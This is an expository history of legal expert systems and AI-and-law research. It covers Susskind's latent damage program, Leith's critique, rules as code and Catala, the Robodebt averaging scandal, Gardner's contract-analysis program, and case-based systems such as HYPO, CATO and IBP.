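The Scottish lawyer Richard Susskind observed that any program that solves legal problems presupposes a theory of what law is, whether or not its designers have thought about one. In *Expert Systems in Law*, Susskind (1987) set out to supply that theory. He found no obstacle in legal philosophy to rule-based systems of limited scope, and he expected them to help general practitioners with problems outside their own field. A question that is easy for a specialist can be hard for everyone else, so a program limited to easy questions may still be useful.

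Susskind tried the idea on Scottish divorce law and then on latent damage, which is damage that nobody notices at first, such as that caused by bad foundations under a house. Under the Latent Damage Act 1986, an owner generally has six years from the damage to sue for negligence, or three years from when the owner could have known of it if that is later, but no more than fifteen years from the negligent act. The Act is short but dense, and lawyers who seldom used it found it hard to work through. In 1988 Phillip Capper and Susskind published *Latent Damage Law*, a program on two floppy disks with a book describing how they had built it. Capper was the expert, and Susskind turned his knowledge into rules.

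The project shows that computer rules are useful for calculating a deadline from given dates, a mechanical task that practitioners easily get wrong. The rules don't settle when an owner *could* have known of a crack in a wall, because that depends on what a reasonable person would have noticed.

### Leith's objections and Kowalski's reply

Philip Leith began a doctorate on legal expert systems in about 1981 but lost faith in them. His *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming* (1986) criticised the Imperial work so sharply that the journal distanced itself from the article. Leith argued that clear legal rules are a fiction, because legal sources support competing readings, have unstated exceptions, and leave judges discretion.

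Leith (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, revisited the dispute, drawing on interviews that he and John Morison had since conducted with barristers. The barristers valued knowledge of procedure above knowledge of legal rules and worried most about facts. One said that the success of almost every case depended on the judge. Leith concluded that law is a contest in which opposing positions develop in response to each other, and he mocked the idea of two lawyers waving rival printouts in court. He also complained that designers had never studied what users needed. A sentencing program for English magistrates, for instance, never got beyond demonstrations.

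Barristers, however, see the same skewed sample of disputes as the courts do. A clerk who accepts that a claimant is 17 is also applying a statute, and no one argues about it. Leith's interviews are good evidence that a rule-based program would be of little use to an advocate, but they provide little evidence about whether it would be useful to a clerk.

Leith's attack on the logic is weaker. He wrote that the group relied on counterfactuals, meaning its if-then rules, and cited a philosopher's verdict that logicians misread the ordinary word "if". But "counterfactual" usually means a statement like the clause about the dead citizen, which the group had itself listed as a difficulty. The common doubts about "if" mostly concern sentences whose conditions are false, since textbook logic counts "if the moon is cheese, Peter is British" as true. Prolog draws conclusions from conditions it has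 established, and that step is valid whether "if" has its ordinary or its logical meaning. The logical weakness was in the treatment of "not", which the group had identified before Leith did.

*The Guardian* reported on the dispute in March 1987 and in April printed a reply from Robert Kowalski, who led the Imperial group. Kowalski and Sergot explained their position more fully in *The Use of Logical Models in Legal Problem Solving* (1990). They proposed programs with a single fixed reading of a statute for the routine administration of complex law. For vague or ambiguous law, they proposed programs that would hold several conflicting readings at once, which they thought better suited to advising citizens and testing draft legislation. They accepted much of what Leith said about interpretation but denied that it defeated the method.

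The group had earlier been less modest. Leith quotes Kowalski writing in 1980 that "there is only one intelligent way to process information", by deduction. In 2001 Kowalski conceded that logic programming had failed to meet some of its most ambitious promises, above all to replace conventional programming languages.

Leith blamed the fashion on public money. The Alvey Programme, a British government scheme for advanced computing, spent about £200 million, and he believed that its support for expert systems deprived every other use of computers in law of funding. That sum covers the whole programme, and he did not say how much went to legal projects.

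### Why agencies adopted rules and law firms mostly did not

By 2010 Leith could find little research on legal expert systems and few firms still selling them. He described those on offer as "not much different from a list of boxes to tick". His account was largely right about law firms, and his own evidence suggests why. Lawyers earn their fees by dealing with uncertain facts, procedure, negotiation and disputed interpretations, and the programs had no rules for these. Publishers feared liability if they sold legal advice directly to the public. Specialists did not need the latent damage program, and a general practitioner might meet such a problem only once in several years. Somebody also had to revise the rules whenever the law changed.

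A benefits agency or tax authority, by contrast, applies the same rules to enormous numbers of people, so encoding them costs little per case. It already holds many of the facts as numbers and dates. It can tell staff how to treat a vague phrase, as the S-Manual did, and its decision stands unless somebody appeals. Much of its work was already the box-ticking that Leith disparaged.

By the late 1980s, Britain's social security department had a program that forecast retirement pensions. In Australia, a Canberra company called SoftLaw encoded legislation for the Department of Veterans' Affairs, and Oracle later bought the technology and sold it to other governments. The French tax administration has calculated income tax since the 1990s from rules written in its own programming language, M. American households have bought tax programs since the 1980s, and more than nine in ten individual returns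 now reach the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) electronically.

Tax programs apply the "good character" solution on a national scale. They work because tax law reduces most questions to amounts and the taxpayer answers the rest. A program can add up business expenses, but the taxpayer decides whether a dinner was a business expense and bears the consequences if the IRS disagrees.

The IRS offered its own free tax-filing program, Direct File, in 2024 and 2025. Its engineers stored the tax rules as a network of linked facts, separate from the screens that taxpayers saw. The software could mark a fact as not yet known, so it did not treat a missing answer on a half-finished return as "no", the mistake that had denied the abandoned infant her citizenship. The agency published the code in 2025 and dropped the service for the 2026 filing season.

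### Rules as code and Catala

Allen had wanted logic to improve statutes before legislatures passed them, and in January 1984 Home Office officials who had helped draft the nationality law told the Imperial group they wanted the same. The rules as code movement has revived this idea. Its supporters want governments to publish an official version of a rule that computers can run, preferably written at the same time as the text, so that agencies and software firms don't each have to translate it themselves. New Zealand officials tried joint drafting by lawyers, policy staff and programmers in 2018, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development published a study of the approach in 2020. Several governments have used OpenFisca, an open-source engine for tax and benefit rules that began in France in 2011. In *Spreadsheets for Legal Reasoning*, a University of Alberta law thesis,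 Jason Morris (2020) defended logic programming for the same purpose, arguing that automation could ease a shortage of legal services.

Catala is a programming language built for statutes. Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko introduced it in 2021, after Merigoux had studied the software that computes French income tax. A Catala file contains the text of the law, with each provision followed directly by its code. A lawyer and a programmer write the code together, one provision at a time, so either can see which words a line of code represents and what must change after an amendment.

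Catala treats general rules and exceptions much as drafters do. Section 121 of the United States tax code lets people who sell their main home keep up to $250,000 of the gain tax-free, or up to $500,000 for many married couples filing jointly. A Catala programmer writes the general rule as it stands and labels the $500,000 limit as an exception to it, whereas a Prolog programmer would have to add "and not a qualifying couple" to the general rule. The computer checks the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, it uses that figure, and if none applies, it uses the general rule. If two exceptions apply and nobody has ranked them, it stops and reports a conflict, where Prolog would have taken whichever rule came first.

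Catala's designers also encoded French family benefits and in doing so found an error in the official implementation. Other researchers and officials have since applied Catala to French housing benefit, and the tax administration has worked on rewriting its income tax calculation in the language. More recently, researchers have had language models draft formal rules of this kind.

Catala's designers said they chose laws that amount to calculations. Catala can correctly calculate the tax on a house sale, but if a couple spent half of each year in Florida, they, the IRS and perhaps a judge still have to decide whether their main home was there.

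### Robodebt

A program can correctly apply a rule that misstates the law. From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Software compared the yearly income employers reported to the tax office with the income recipients reported to the benefits agency. If the figures did not match, the agency told the recipient to explain the difference. If the recipient did not reply or could not find old payslips, the software divided the year's income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight.

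Australian law set these benefits according to the income of each fortnight. For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no earnings. Her income would average A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so the software would treat her as having earned that amount in every fortnight on benefits without reporting it, and the agency would demand money back. The arithmetic was correct, but the statute did not allow officials to use an average as proof of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight.

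Section 1(2) of the nationality statute is a lawful presumption because Parliament chose to count missing evidence in the baby's favour and wrote that into the Act. Robodebt counted missing payslips against the recipient, though no legislature had made that choice. The agency had also removed the person who might have noticed the problem. Robodebt turned discrepancies into debts, whereas the Imperial group's proposed program would have flagged them for a clerk to resolve.

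In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised in this way against Deanna Amato was not valid. By then it had demanded more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people, and it later agreed to refund what it had collected. In July 2023 a royal commission reported that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before it began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. Setting each line of code beside the section it implements, as Catala's designers recommend, would have shown that no section supported the averaging rule, but the officials responsible already had that warning in writing and went ahead.

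## Gardner's program for contract questions, 1984–1987

The Imperial College program left vague conditions such as "good character" for a person to settle. Anne Gardner wanted a program that could identify which conditions were in doubt. *The Design of a Legal Analysis Program* (Gardner, 1983) outlined one that would separate questions it had enough information to resolve from those competent lawyers could argue either way. It would answer the easy questions and show the consequences of each possible answer to the hard ones.

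Gardner had a law degree and a doctorate in computer science, both from Stanford. In her 1984 dissertation, *Artificial intelligence approach to legal reasoning*, she remarked that legal writers had more often assumed the distinction between hard and clear cases than explored it. She proposed some first heuristics that a program might use to draw the distinction. MIT Press published a revised version in 1987, and Susskind, in *Critical note*, welcomed it as the first book on AI and law.

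The program's task came from law school "issue spotter" exam questions, which tell a story full of legal doubts. Students earn marks by finding the doubts and explaining how each affects the outcome. Gardner chose stories about whether two parties had made a contract. Evens (1989), reviewing Gardner's book *An Artificial Intelligence Approach to Legal Reasoning*, gave two reasons why this suited the project. The problems need little legal background, and they depend more on decided cases than on statutes, so rules guide the answer without fully determining it. American scholars had also condensed the cases into numbered rules in the Restatement of Contracts, which judges don't have to follow but which a programmer could encode.

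### A carload of salt

Gardner used one story throughout the book. On July 1 a company telegraphs a salt supplier to say that it has customers waiting and needs a carload immediately. It asks, "Will you supply carload at $2.40 per cwt?" (A cwt, or hundredweight, is 100 pounds.) The supplier receives the telegram that day but does not reply until July 12, when it wires "Accept your offer carload of salt" and adds that it will ship at once and wants cash on delivery.

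On July 13 the buyer sends its standard purchase order by air mail. On the front, the buyer accepts the seller's July 12 offer and fills in one carload at $2.40. A printed term on the back gives the buyer 30 days after delivery to pay. Later that day another supplier offers salt at $2.30. The buyer immediately wires the seller to reject the offer and say to ignore the purchase order. The seller gets the telegram on July 13 and the purchase order on July 14. Do the two companies have a contract?

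*Contract Formation* explains that people usually make a bargain in two steps. One party makes an offer, stating what it will do and what it wants in exchange, and the other accepts. Under the Restatement rules reproduced in *Contracts in U.S. Common Law*, an offer can end before acceptance through rejection, a counter-offer, lapse of time, withdrawal by the party that made it, or death.

Almost every message in the story is therefore open to dispute. The buyer's first telegram may be an offer or only an inquiry. The seller took eleven days to answer a company that needed salt immediately, which may have been too long, and its reply added a demand for cash on delivery. The purchase order accepts the seller's terms on the front and contradicts them on the back. The buyer then changed its mind, and the message saying so arrived before its mailed acceptance. A good student identifies these doubts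 and works through each one, but is not expected to settle them all.

### Turning telegrams into logic

Gardner's program could not read English, so she translated the story by hand into MRS, a logic language developed at Stanford. In simplified form, the first six words of the seller's reply became:

```
sentence S21: "Accept your offer carload of salt"
    takes for granted:  an offer to Seller exists,
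                        for an exchange involving one carload of salt
    content:            Seller accepts that offer
    literal force:      a declaration
```

The original took at least nine nested statements, which Greenspun reproduces. Gardner recorded the "literal force" because people make contracts through speech acts, the philosophical term for utterances that perform actions. A trader who wires "I accept" is accepting, whereas one who wires "salt is scarce" is only describing the market. A sentence's literal form does not always match what the sender is doing with it. The buyer's "Will you supply carload" is a question in form, but a company that sends it with a price and a quantity may be making an offer. According to Evens, the program first determined whether a speech act effectively amounted to a declaration and then checked whether the declaration was a legal act such as an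 offer.

The program also needed commonsense knowledge that lawyers leave unstated. Gardner wrote rules that arranged terms in a hierarchy, from the general "event" down to the specific "beginning of a transfer by mail". With these rules, the program could infer that mailing a purchase order is an event and that the order is on its way to the seller but has not yet arrived.

### States, rules and fact patterns

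Gardner represented the stages of a deal with an augmented transition network, which other researchers used to analyse sentences. Such a network moves from state to state as it reads each word, and each state accepts only certain kinds of word next. Gardner's network read events instead of words. Greenspun, citing the book, counts four states and ten arrows between them. The parties may have no legal relations, a pending offer, a contract, or a contract with a pending proposal to modify it. An offer takes them from no relations to a pending offer, and an acceptance takes them on to a contract. The sequence of events can end in any state.

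About 20 legal rules determined when the program could follow an arrow. The rule for an offer had nine conditions, including that the terms be reasonably certain and that the person making the offer appear ready to be bound by it. Where rules conflicted, Gardner kept both sides, whereas the nationality program held a single reading of the Act. A program for American law needs both sides, as the seller's reply shows. Under the traditional rule, a reply that changes the terms is a counter-offer, which rejects and replaces the original offer. The Uniform Commercial Code, which American states have adopted for sales of goods, can treat a definite reply as an acceptance even if it adds a term, and treats the addition as a proposal. Thomas Gordon (1990), in *An Abductive Theory of Legal Issues*, explains that Gardner grouped her rules into sets and could mark two sets as competing.

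A rule may require that the buyer appear ready to be bound, while no further rule defines that phrase. For such terms, Gardner supplied about 100 generalised fact patterns, each describing a kind of situation that the term does or does not cover. Rissland and colleagues point out that these were prototypes, not precedents. The program could not cite them to a court, but it could use them to detect doubt about whether a term applied.

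### Telling easy questions from hard ones

Whenever the program had to decide whether a legal term applied to the facts, it went through roughly these steps:

1. If legal rules define the term, apply them. If competing rules give different answers, the question is hard.
2. If no legal rule defines the term, look for an answer in the commonsense rules. Treat that answer as tentative.
3. Search the fact patterns for one that fits the facts and gives the opposite answer.
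4. If there is a tentative answer and no pattern opposes it, the question is easy and the tentative answer stands. If a pattern opposes it, the question is hard.
5. If common sense gives no answer, use the patterns alone. The question is easy if all the patterns that fit agree, and hard if they disagree or if none fits.

When a question was hard, the program kept both answers and continued the analysis separately under each.

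The search for an opposing pattern is the most original part of the program. By common sense, Fuller's memorial truck is a vehicle, and a program that stopped there would exclude it from the park. With a stored pattern about monuments, the program would instead report the question as hard. It would not need to understand the purpose of the rule, but someone would have to think of monuments in advance.

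Two telegrams illustrate the steps on the salt story. Suppose the buyer had asked only, "What do you charge for salt?" Common sense suggests that a person who asks a price has not committed to buying anything. If no pattern points the other way, the question is easy, and the buyer has made no offer. If the buyer had instead wired, "Ship one carload at $2.40, will pay on arrival," common sense would suggest a commitment. Under the same condition, the question is again easy, and the buyer has made an offer.

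The buyer's real telegram lies between the two. The program could not determine whether it met two of the nine conditions for an offer, that the terms be reasonably certain and that the buyer appear ready to be bound. Under the Restatement, terms are reasonably certain if they would allow a court to tell whether someone had broken the contract and to choose a remedy. The telegram names the goods, the amount and the price but omits the grade of salt, the place of delivery and the time of payment. These omissions also bear on whether the buyer appeared ready to be bound, because the Restatement adds that missing terms may show that a party did not mean to make an offer.

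The program produced eight possible outcomes when it searched for an offer. Only one led to a pending offer, and the other seven left the parties with no legal relations. Some of the seven were absurd, including one in which the program had tried to treat the buyer's remark about having customers as the offer. Two of the seven deserved attention because they differed from the successful analysis only on a condition that was really in doubt. In one the terms were too uncertain, and in the other they were certain enough but the buyer did not appear ready to be bound. Since neither created legal relations, the program merged them, which left two outcomes, "offer pending" and "no offer".

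### Nine analyses of one story

The program then analyzed the seller's reply twice, once assuming that an offer was pending and once assuming that none was, and it branched again at each further hard question. By the end of the story it had nine analyses, and it did not choose among them. Its output was a tree in which each fork marked a hard question and each complete path was a possible account of the parties' dealings.

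In sketching a more convenient version of the program, Greenspun traces two paths whose outcomes depend on how the purchase order is classified. Both treat the first telegram as an offer and the seller's reply, which demanded cash, as a counter-offer. If the purchase order was a further counter-offer because it asked for 30 days to pay, neither side has yet accepted an offer. The buyer's last telegram then withdraws the buyer's counter-offer in time, and there is no contract. But if the purchase order accepted the seller's terms and merely proposed a change in the payment date, a contract may exist.

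The second path depends on when the acceptance took effect. American courts generally hold that an acceptance sent by post binds both parties once the sender posts it. Under that rule, the buyer had a contract before it heard about the cheaper salt, and its last telegram came too late. If an acceptance took effect only on arrival, the telegram would have come first, by a day. Greenspun thought Gardner was right to treat these two steps differently. Nobody would dispute that accepting a pending offer makes a contract, so precedents on the point are useless, but a lawyer would look to precedent on whether a telegram can cancel an acceptance already in the post.

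Gardner ran the program on other exam problems about contracts, but Greenspun counts only a handful in the book. Gardner judged that it performed adequately on a narrow class of problems and appeared extensible to other areas of law. These tests are modest evidence, because Gardner wrote the rules and patterns, translated the problems, and knew how the program worked, so she could add a rule whenever it branched too much. Nobody gave it a large set of unfamiliar problems and compared the issues it found with those law professors found.

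### When every question looks hard

Rissland objected that the test for hard questions would break down if the program had a realistic collection of cases. Gardner's 100 patterns were few and tidy, so often none of them opposed the commonsense answer. But lawyers have litigated most important legal terms many times, with wins on both sides. With enough real cases, the program would find an opposing example for almost any answer and report almost every question as hard.

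In *Moulton v. Kershaw* (1884), a seller wrote that it was "authorized to offer" salt in full carloads at 85 cents a barrel, and the Wisconsin court held that the letter was not an offer. In *Fairmount Glass Works v. Crunden-Martin Woodenware* (1899), a Kentucky court held that a glassmaker's price quotation was an offer. If Gardner had stored both decisions as examples, any message quoting a price for goods by the carload would have matched one example that was an offer and one that was not.

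Rissland's own research suggested fixing this by comparing the opposing cases as well as detecting them. A question would then be hard only when the best cases on each side were about equally close to the facts. The Wisconsin letter did not fix how much salt the buyer could order, while the Kentucky quotation answered an inquiry about ten carloads of jars. The buyer in Gardner's story asked for one carload, so its telegram is closer to the Kentucky case in how certain the terms are. This comparison requires a measure of closeness, which Gardner's program lacked. Rissland and her student Kevin Ashley were already developing one for real precedents in the mid-1980s.

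Greenspun worried that the program would produce too many branches. Each independent hard question with two answers doubles the number of analyses, so ten such questions yield 1,024, which a computer can easily produce but a lawyer cannot use. He saw no reason why the program would not classify half the questions in an unfamiliar case as hard. Merging outcomes that lead to the same state, as Gardner did with the first telegram, slows the growth but does not stop it.

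Gordon suspected a subtler fault, that the program flagged questions that made no difference to the result. It seemed to him to examine each condition as it came up, without checking whether the answer affected the existence of a contract. Suppose a buyer's first message may or may not have been an offer, but the seller's reply was certainly an offer and the buyer then accepted it without conditions. The parties have a contract either way, so a student would earn no marks for discussing whether the first message was an offer. Gordon admitted that the book's description of the program was too abstract for him to be sure of this.

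In his own theory, a program would start from the conclusion that a contract exists and search a stock of reasonable but conflicting interpretations of the law for the smallest consistent sets that would prove it. An issue is a proposition in such a set that nobody has yet conceded, so an irrelevant doubt can never count as one. A case is clear if all known interpretations lead to the same result. Whether a case is clear therefore depends on what courts have said so far, and a later decision may make a clear case hard or the reverse.

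Susskind also complained that legal philosophers had failed to separate cases that look clear beforehand from cases that prove clear in hindsight, and that Gardner had adopted their vocabulary. The difference matters to anybody using such a program because a company, for example, wants to know before it sends a telegram whether the wording will cause trouble. He also found her philosophy of law thin. She relied on a few well-known theorists without explaining the choice, and never mentioned Jeremy Bentham, Hans Kelsen or Joseph Raz, whose work challenged some of her basic assumptions. He accepted her main idea of basing a program on legal theory but doubted that her heuristics would work in larger areas of law, and added that it "would be nice to see a working system".

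### The coast of Alaska

Gardner later tested her ideas against a real dispute. In *United States v. Alaska*, the federal government and the state both claimed submerged land off Alaska's north coast that might contain oil. The Supreme Court appointed the Stanford law professor Keith Mann as Special Master to hear the evidence, and Gardner worked with him. Mann submitted a 565-page report in 1996, and the Court decided the case the next year. In *Rules and Cases for Legal Reasoning*, written afterwards, Gardner concluded that existing programs, including her own, could account for a "disappointingly small" share of the reasoning.

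Gardner's contract program worked from a fixed set of rules. The Alaska dispute began with one statute, which gives each state a three-mile belt of seabed measured from its coastline, and a treaty that defines the coastline. But the parties also disagreed about a mile-long pier, and the federal government argued for an exception by citing a law on the Trans-Alaska pipeline, another on the powers of army engineers, and several judge-made rules. Mann's report cites more than forty statutes, which nobody could have listed before the argument began.

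Her program also took the logical form of each rule as given, apart from the conflicts she had marked. The treaty's definition of a bay combines general conditions with a geometrical test. The indentation must be "well-marked" and contain landlocked waters, and its area must be at least that of a semicircle whose diameter is the line across its mouth. One disputed stretch, southern Harrison Bay, had a mouth about 12 nautical miles wide, so it needed an area of at least 57 square nautical miles, and both sides agreed that it passed. Alaska then argued that any indentation that passes the geometrical test automatically meets the general conditions. The wording does not support that reading, but Alaska relied on the treaty's drafting history, and scholars had raised the same question. Mann rejected the argument but still could not tell whether the general conditions were separate requirements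 or overlapping descriptions of one, so he weighed them together as factors.

This left the question of whether the water was "landlocked", an open-textured term. Mann had maps of five earlier formations with the same two-armed shape and the decision on each. He ranked them numerically by how nearly land surrounded the water, and southern Harrison Bay fell within the landlocked range. Neither side objected to his conclusion. Comparing precedents settled a question that a program relying on definitions would have had to leave open.

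The same method failed for a chain of islands nearby. Alaska wanted Mann to treat them like similar islands off Louisiana and Mississippi, but past decisions on islands rested on theories that were unclear and sometimes inconsistent, so matching the geography proved nothing. Mann had to examine the reasons behind the decisions, which a store of fact patterns does not contain. For other points he used sources that nobody would have put into a collection of coastal cases, such as a decision on an unrelated subject holding that eight years is long enough to count as "permanent", and the minutes of a committee of federal officials.

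### What the hand translation left unsolved

Users of Gardner's program had to write the facts in its formal language. Susskind thought this ruled out commercial use, since few lawyers would learn such a notation to analyse one dispute. He distinguished "purists" like Gardner, who build programs to understand legal reasoning, from "pragmatists", who want working tools that ask the user questions. A pragmatist's program would let the lawyer choose between "offer" and "inquiry" from a menu. Gardner objected that this design leaves the user to make the judgment she wanted to study. Susskind replied that it merely requires a more intelligent user.

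Greenspun was harsher, suggesting in 1994 that litigating a contract case through the appeal court might be less trouble than restating its facts in MRS. Gardner had conceded in her conclusion that manual encoding was "not convenient" and that automatic encoding required abilities that the language programs of the time lacked. Greenspun added that a computer able to read English well enough to do the encoding would not need her program, since it could read the law reports itself. That does not follow, because a program may read a telegram correctly and still fail to recognise that lawyers disagree about its effect. Only Gardner's project had treated recognising such disagreement as a task in its own right.

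Translation also involves legal judgment. Whoever encoded the seller's telegram had to decide that "your offer" presupposes an earlier offer from the buyer. That is a fair reading, but the buyer may never have made an offer, and the seller may have written "accept" because it misunderstood an inquiry. The program could use its rules to test whether the buyer had made an offer because Gardner had kept the seller's description separate from the fact of an offer. A less careful encoder would have recorded that an offer existed, which would have settled the hard question about the first telegram before the program ran.

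The word "immediately" poses a similar problem. A lawyer who reads in the telegrams that the buyer needed salt at once and that the seller waited eleven days will wonder whether the offer had lapsed. The program can raise that issue only if someone has encoded both the urgency and the dates and has supplied a rule or pattern about delay. If the encoder omits the word as a mere business detail, the program will report no doubt on the point, just as it would if the question were easy.

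## Programs that argue from precedent, 1984–2010s

Gardner's program detected doubt using fact patterns that a lawyer could not have cited in court. According to *Case-based reasoning and law* (Rissland, Ashley and Branting, 2005), HYPO was the first legal program to reason with actual precedents. Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley first described it in 1984, and Ashley completed it as a doctoral project at the University of Massachusetts. The name is short for "hypothetical", because the project began with the way law professors and judges change the facts of a case to see whether the answer changes. HYPO produced the arguments each side could make about a question, whereas Gardner's program reported that the question was hard.

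### Comparing cases by dimensions

HYPO deals with American trade-secret law. A company that accuses a rival of taking its secret must show that the information was valuable, that the company made reasonable efforts to keep it secret, and that the rival misappropriated it. A rival misappropriates information by using it while knowing it to be confidential or by getting it through dubious means such as bribery. Rivals usually reply that the information was available from legitimate sources or that they developed it themselves.

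Everyday resemblance is a poor guide to which precedents matter. *HYPO'S legacy* (Bench-Capon, 2017) cites a line of cases in which judges treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly similar to a car because all of them had hidden dangers. Rissland and Ashley therefore described cases by dimensions, which are features that vary by degree, with each step strengthening one side and weakening the other.

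HYPO has 13 dimensions. One counts the outsiders to whom the plaintiff disclosed the secret, and the plaintiff's case weakens as the number rises. Another places the plaintiff's security measures on an eight-point scale, from minimal measures to non-disclosure agreements with employees. Some dimensions have only one point. For instance, a bribe to the plaintiff's employee helps the plaintiff, but the absence of a bribe doesn't help the defendant. Each dimension applies only when a case meets certain conditions. If a case meets only some of them, HYPO records a near miss.

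HYPO had 33 precedents, and most of them used no more than four or five dimensions. Statistical methods would have needed hundreds or thousands of precedents, so HYPO ranked them by the dimensions they shared with the new case. One precedent was more "on point" than another only if it shared every dimension that the other shared and at least one more. In a dispute over blind rivets, one precedent shared three dimensions with the new case and another shared two, but neither outranked the other because the two were not both among the three. HYPO arranged the precedents in a branching diagram, the claim lattice, with the new case at the top. Each branch suggested a different way to argue.

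### One dispute through three plies

A three-ply argument cites a precedent, gives the opponent's response and ends with a rebuttal. *Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) works through an example based on *Crown Industries v. Kawneer*. Crown developed a hydraulic power pack for automatic door openers. It sold the packs to five retail establishments and disclosed details to a third party, and a Crown employee disclosed more to Kawneer. Kawneer had a competing product after six years of work, and Crown sued.

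Only the dimension for disclosed secrets fully applied. The dimension for restricted disclosure was a near miss, because it requires that some of the people who learned the secret had agreed to keep it, and none had. HYPO produced this argument, starting with the defendant:

1. Kawneer cites *Midland-Ross v. Sunbeam* and *Midland-Ross v. Yokana*. In both, the plaintiff had disclosed its secrets to outsiders and lost, so Crown should lose too.
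2. Crown distinguishes the *Sunbeam* case, where the plaintiff had told 100 outsiders and Crown had told only seven. It then cites *Data General*, in which the plaintiff won despite telling 6,000.
3. Kawneer distinguishes *Data General*, because the 6,000 had agreed to keep the secret and Crown's outsiders had not.

(The seven are presumably the five buyers, the third party and Kawneer, though elsewhere the paper gives the number as five.)

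HYPO then uses the near miss to construct a hypothetical in which Crown's outsiders had also agreed to secrecy. *Data General* would share two dimensions with Crown's case, while Kawneer's precedents would share only one of them. Crown could cite *Data General* as the closer case, which would shift the balance of the argument in its favor. A lawyer who reads this output learns which fact to look for in the client's files.

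HYPO does not name a winner, because Ashley and Rissland held that such disputes seldom have one right answer. But it can compare the closest precedents on each side, which answers Rissland's objection to Gardner's test for hard questions. On the actual facts, Kawneer had two closest precedents and Crown had none, so an opposing case such as *Data General* did not by itself make the question hard.

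Ashley and Rissland pointed out that the court, which ruled against Crown in 1971, had relied on the same *Sunbeam* decision that HYPO found. But HYPO did not find the court's reason for following it, which was that selling the packs was itself a public disclosure, even if an engineer would have had to disable and examine one to find the secret. By that reasoning, it makes no difference whether Crown told seven people or a hundred, so the first reply HYPO gave Crown would have failed.

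### CATO's factors

Ashley moved to the University of Pittsburgh in 1989, where he and a student, Vincent Aleven, built CATO to teach law students how to distinguish precedents. CATO describes each case by which of 26 factors are present. Each factor always favors the same side, and *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) lists 13 for each side. An analyst reads each opinion and notes which factors it contains.

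Factors discard information that HYPO kept. Crown's seven disclosures and the hundred in the *Sunbeam* case both become "secrets disclosed to outsiders", so Crown could no longer argue that it had told far fewer people. As Bench-Capon observes, the analyst also decides where a feature stops helping one side and starts helping the other, although lawyers often argue about that point.

Factors make cases easy to compare. Suppose a plaintiff cites a precedent that an earlier plaintiff won. The defendant can distinguish it only by showing that the earlier plaintiff had a favorable factor that this one lacks, or that this defendant has a favorable factor that the earlier one lacked. Every other difference makes the new case stronger for the plaintiff, so CATO can detect the mistake when a student relies on one.

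Some usable differences between cases matter more than others. CATO judges them with a factor hierarchy, which links each factor to the broader legal questions it bears on. Suppose the defendant in the earlier case bribed an employee, while the defendant in the new case did not but deceived the plaintiff. Both acts support a finding that the defendant used improper means, so the plaintiff can downplay the missing bribe by pointing to the deception. If the new case contained neither the deception nor any other sign of improper means, the defendant could emphasise the missing bribe instead.

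Rissland and colleagues report that, in a controlled experiment, CATO taught the basic skills of arguing from cases as effectively as an accomplished human instructor. CATO's model of argument was therefore good enough to teach from, at least for beginners, but the experiment did not test whether the model covered what experienced lawyers do.

### Mixing rules with cases

*A history of AI and Law in 50 papers* (Bench-Capon, Araszkiewicz and colleagues, 2012) reports that a panel at the first international conference on AI and law, in Boston in 1987, presented rules and cases as competing approaches. Rissland and another of her students, David Skalak, combined the two in CABARET, a program that dealt with the American tax deduction for a home office.

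CABARET alternated between a rule-based program and a HYPO-style program, and each could assign tasks to the other. If a professor met every condition for the home-office deduction except that the office be her principal place of business, the rules alone would reject her claim, but CABARET would search for precedents showing that an office like hers does count, or that courts have not always insisted on the condition. It could also look for cases against a taxpayer who appeared to meet every condition.

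Karl Branting's GREBE also used cases when its rules did not settle a question, but it reused parts of precedents. It stored a judge's explanation of why particular facts satisfied a legal term, then looked for matching facts in the new case. Branting had an expert grade analyses by GREBE and by law students without knowing which were GREBE's, and GREBE's compared favorably with the students'. The test had only one grader, but it assessed the reasons given for an answer, which a count of correct outcomes does not.

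### Predicting outcomes with Issue-Based Prediction

HYPO and CATO argued for whichever side the user chose. Ashley and Stefanie Brüninghaus adapted CATO's method to predict who would win, in a program called Issue-Based Prediction, or IBP. It began with the structure of the law as the Restatement of Torts sets it out:

```
plaintiff wins if
    the information was valuable and
    the plaintiff kept it secret and
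    (the defendant used improper means, or
     the defendant used the information
         in breach of a confidential relationship)
```

IBP assigns the factors in a new case to these issues. If all the factors on an issue favor one side, that side wins the issue. If they conflict, IBP looks up precedents with the same factors, forms a hypothesis about which side should win, and tries to explain away the precedents that went the other way. It then combines its findings on the issues to predict the result. A "knock-out" factor raises a side's chance of winning by at least 80 per cent over its usual chance. IBP ignores an issue that has only weak factors, which raise that chance by less than 20 per cent.

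In a test on about 185 cases, IBP predicted 170 correctly and 15 incorrectly and gave no answer in one, a success rate of about 92 per cent. A general-purpose program that learned rules from the same data scored 88 per cent, and a version of IBP that used the issues but not the precedents scored 73 per cent. HYPO's method was right in 127 cases and wrong in nine, but it gave no answer in 50 because it was not designed for prediction.

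The precedents therefore contributed a great deal, but IBP's advantage over a program with no legal knowledge was only about four percentage points. The figures also depend on how people prepared the cases. Analysts took the factors from published opinions. Judges write these after deciding who should win, and they naturally stress the facts that support their decision. A lawyer predicting a case before trial has only the client's and the opponent's versions of the facts.

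### Rules that conflict

While these programs compared cases, researchers in the rule-based tradition sought a way to handle rules that contradict each other. Prolog tries rules in order and a Catala programmer ranks exceptions in advance, but lawyers often disagree about which rule prevails. *Argument in Artificial Intelligence and Law* (Bench-Capon, 1995) describes the approach that Henry Prakken, Giovanni Sartor and Jaap Hage developed. The program derives an argument from each rule, compares the arguments, and accepts the conclusion of the preferred one. This reasoning is defeasible, meaning that a new argument can overturn a previously justified conclusion.

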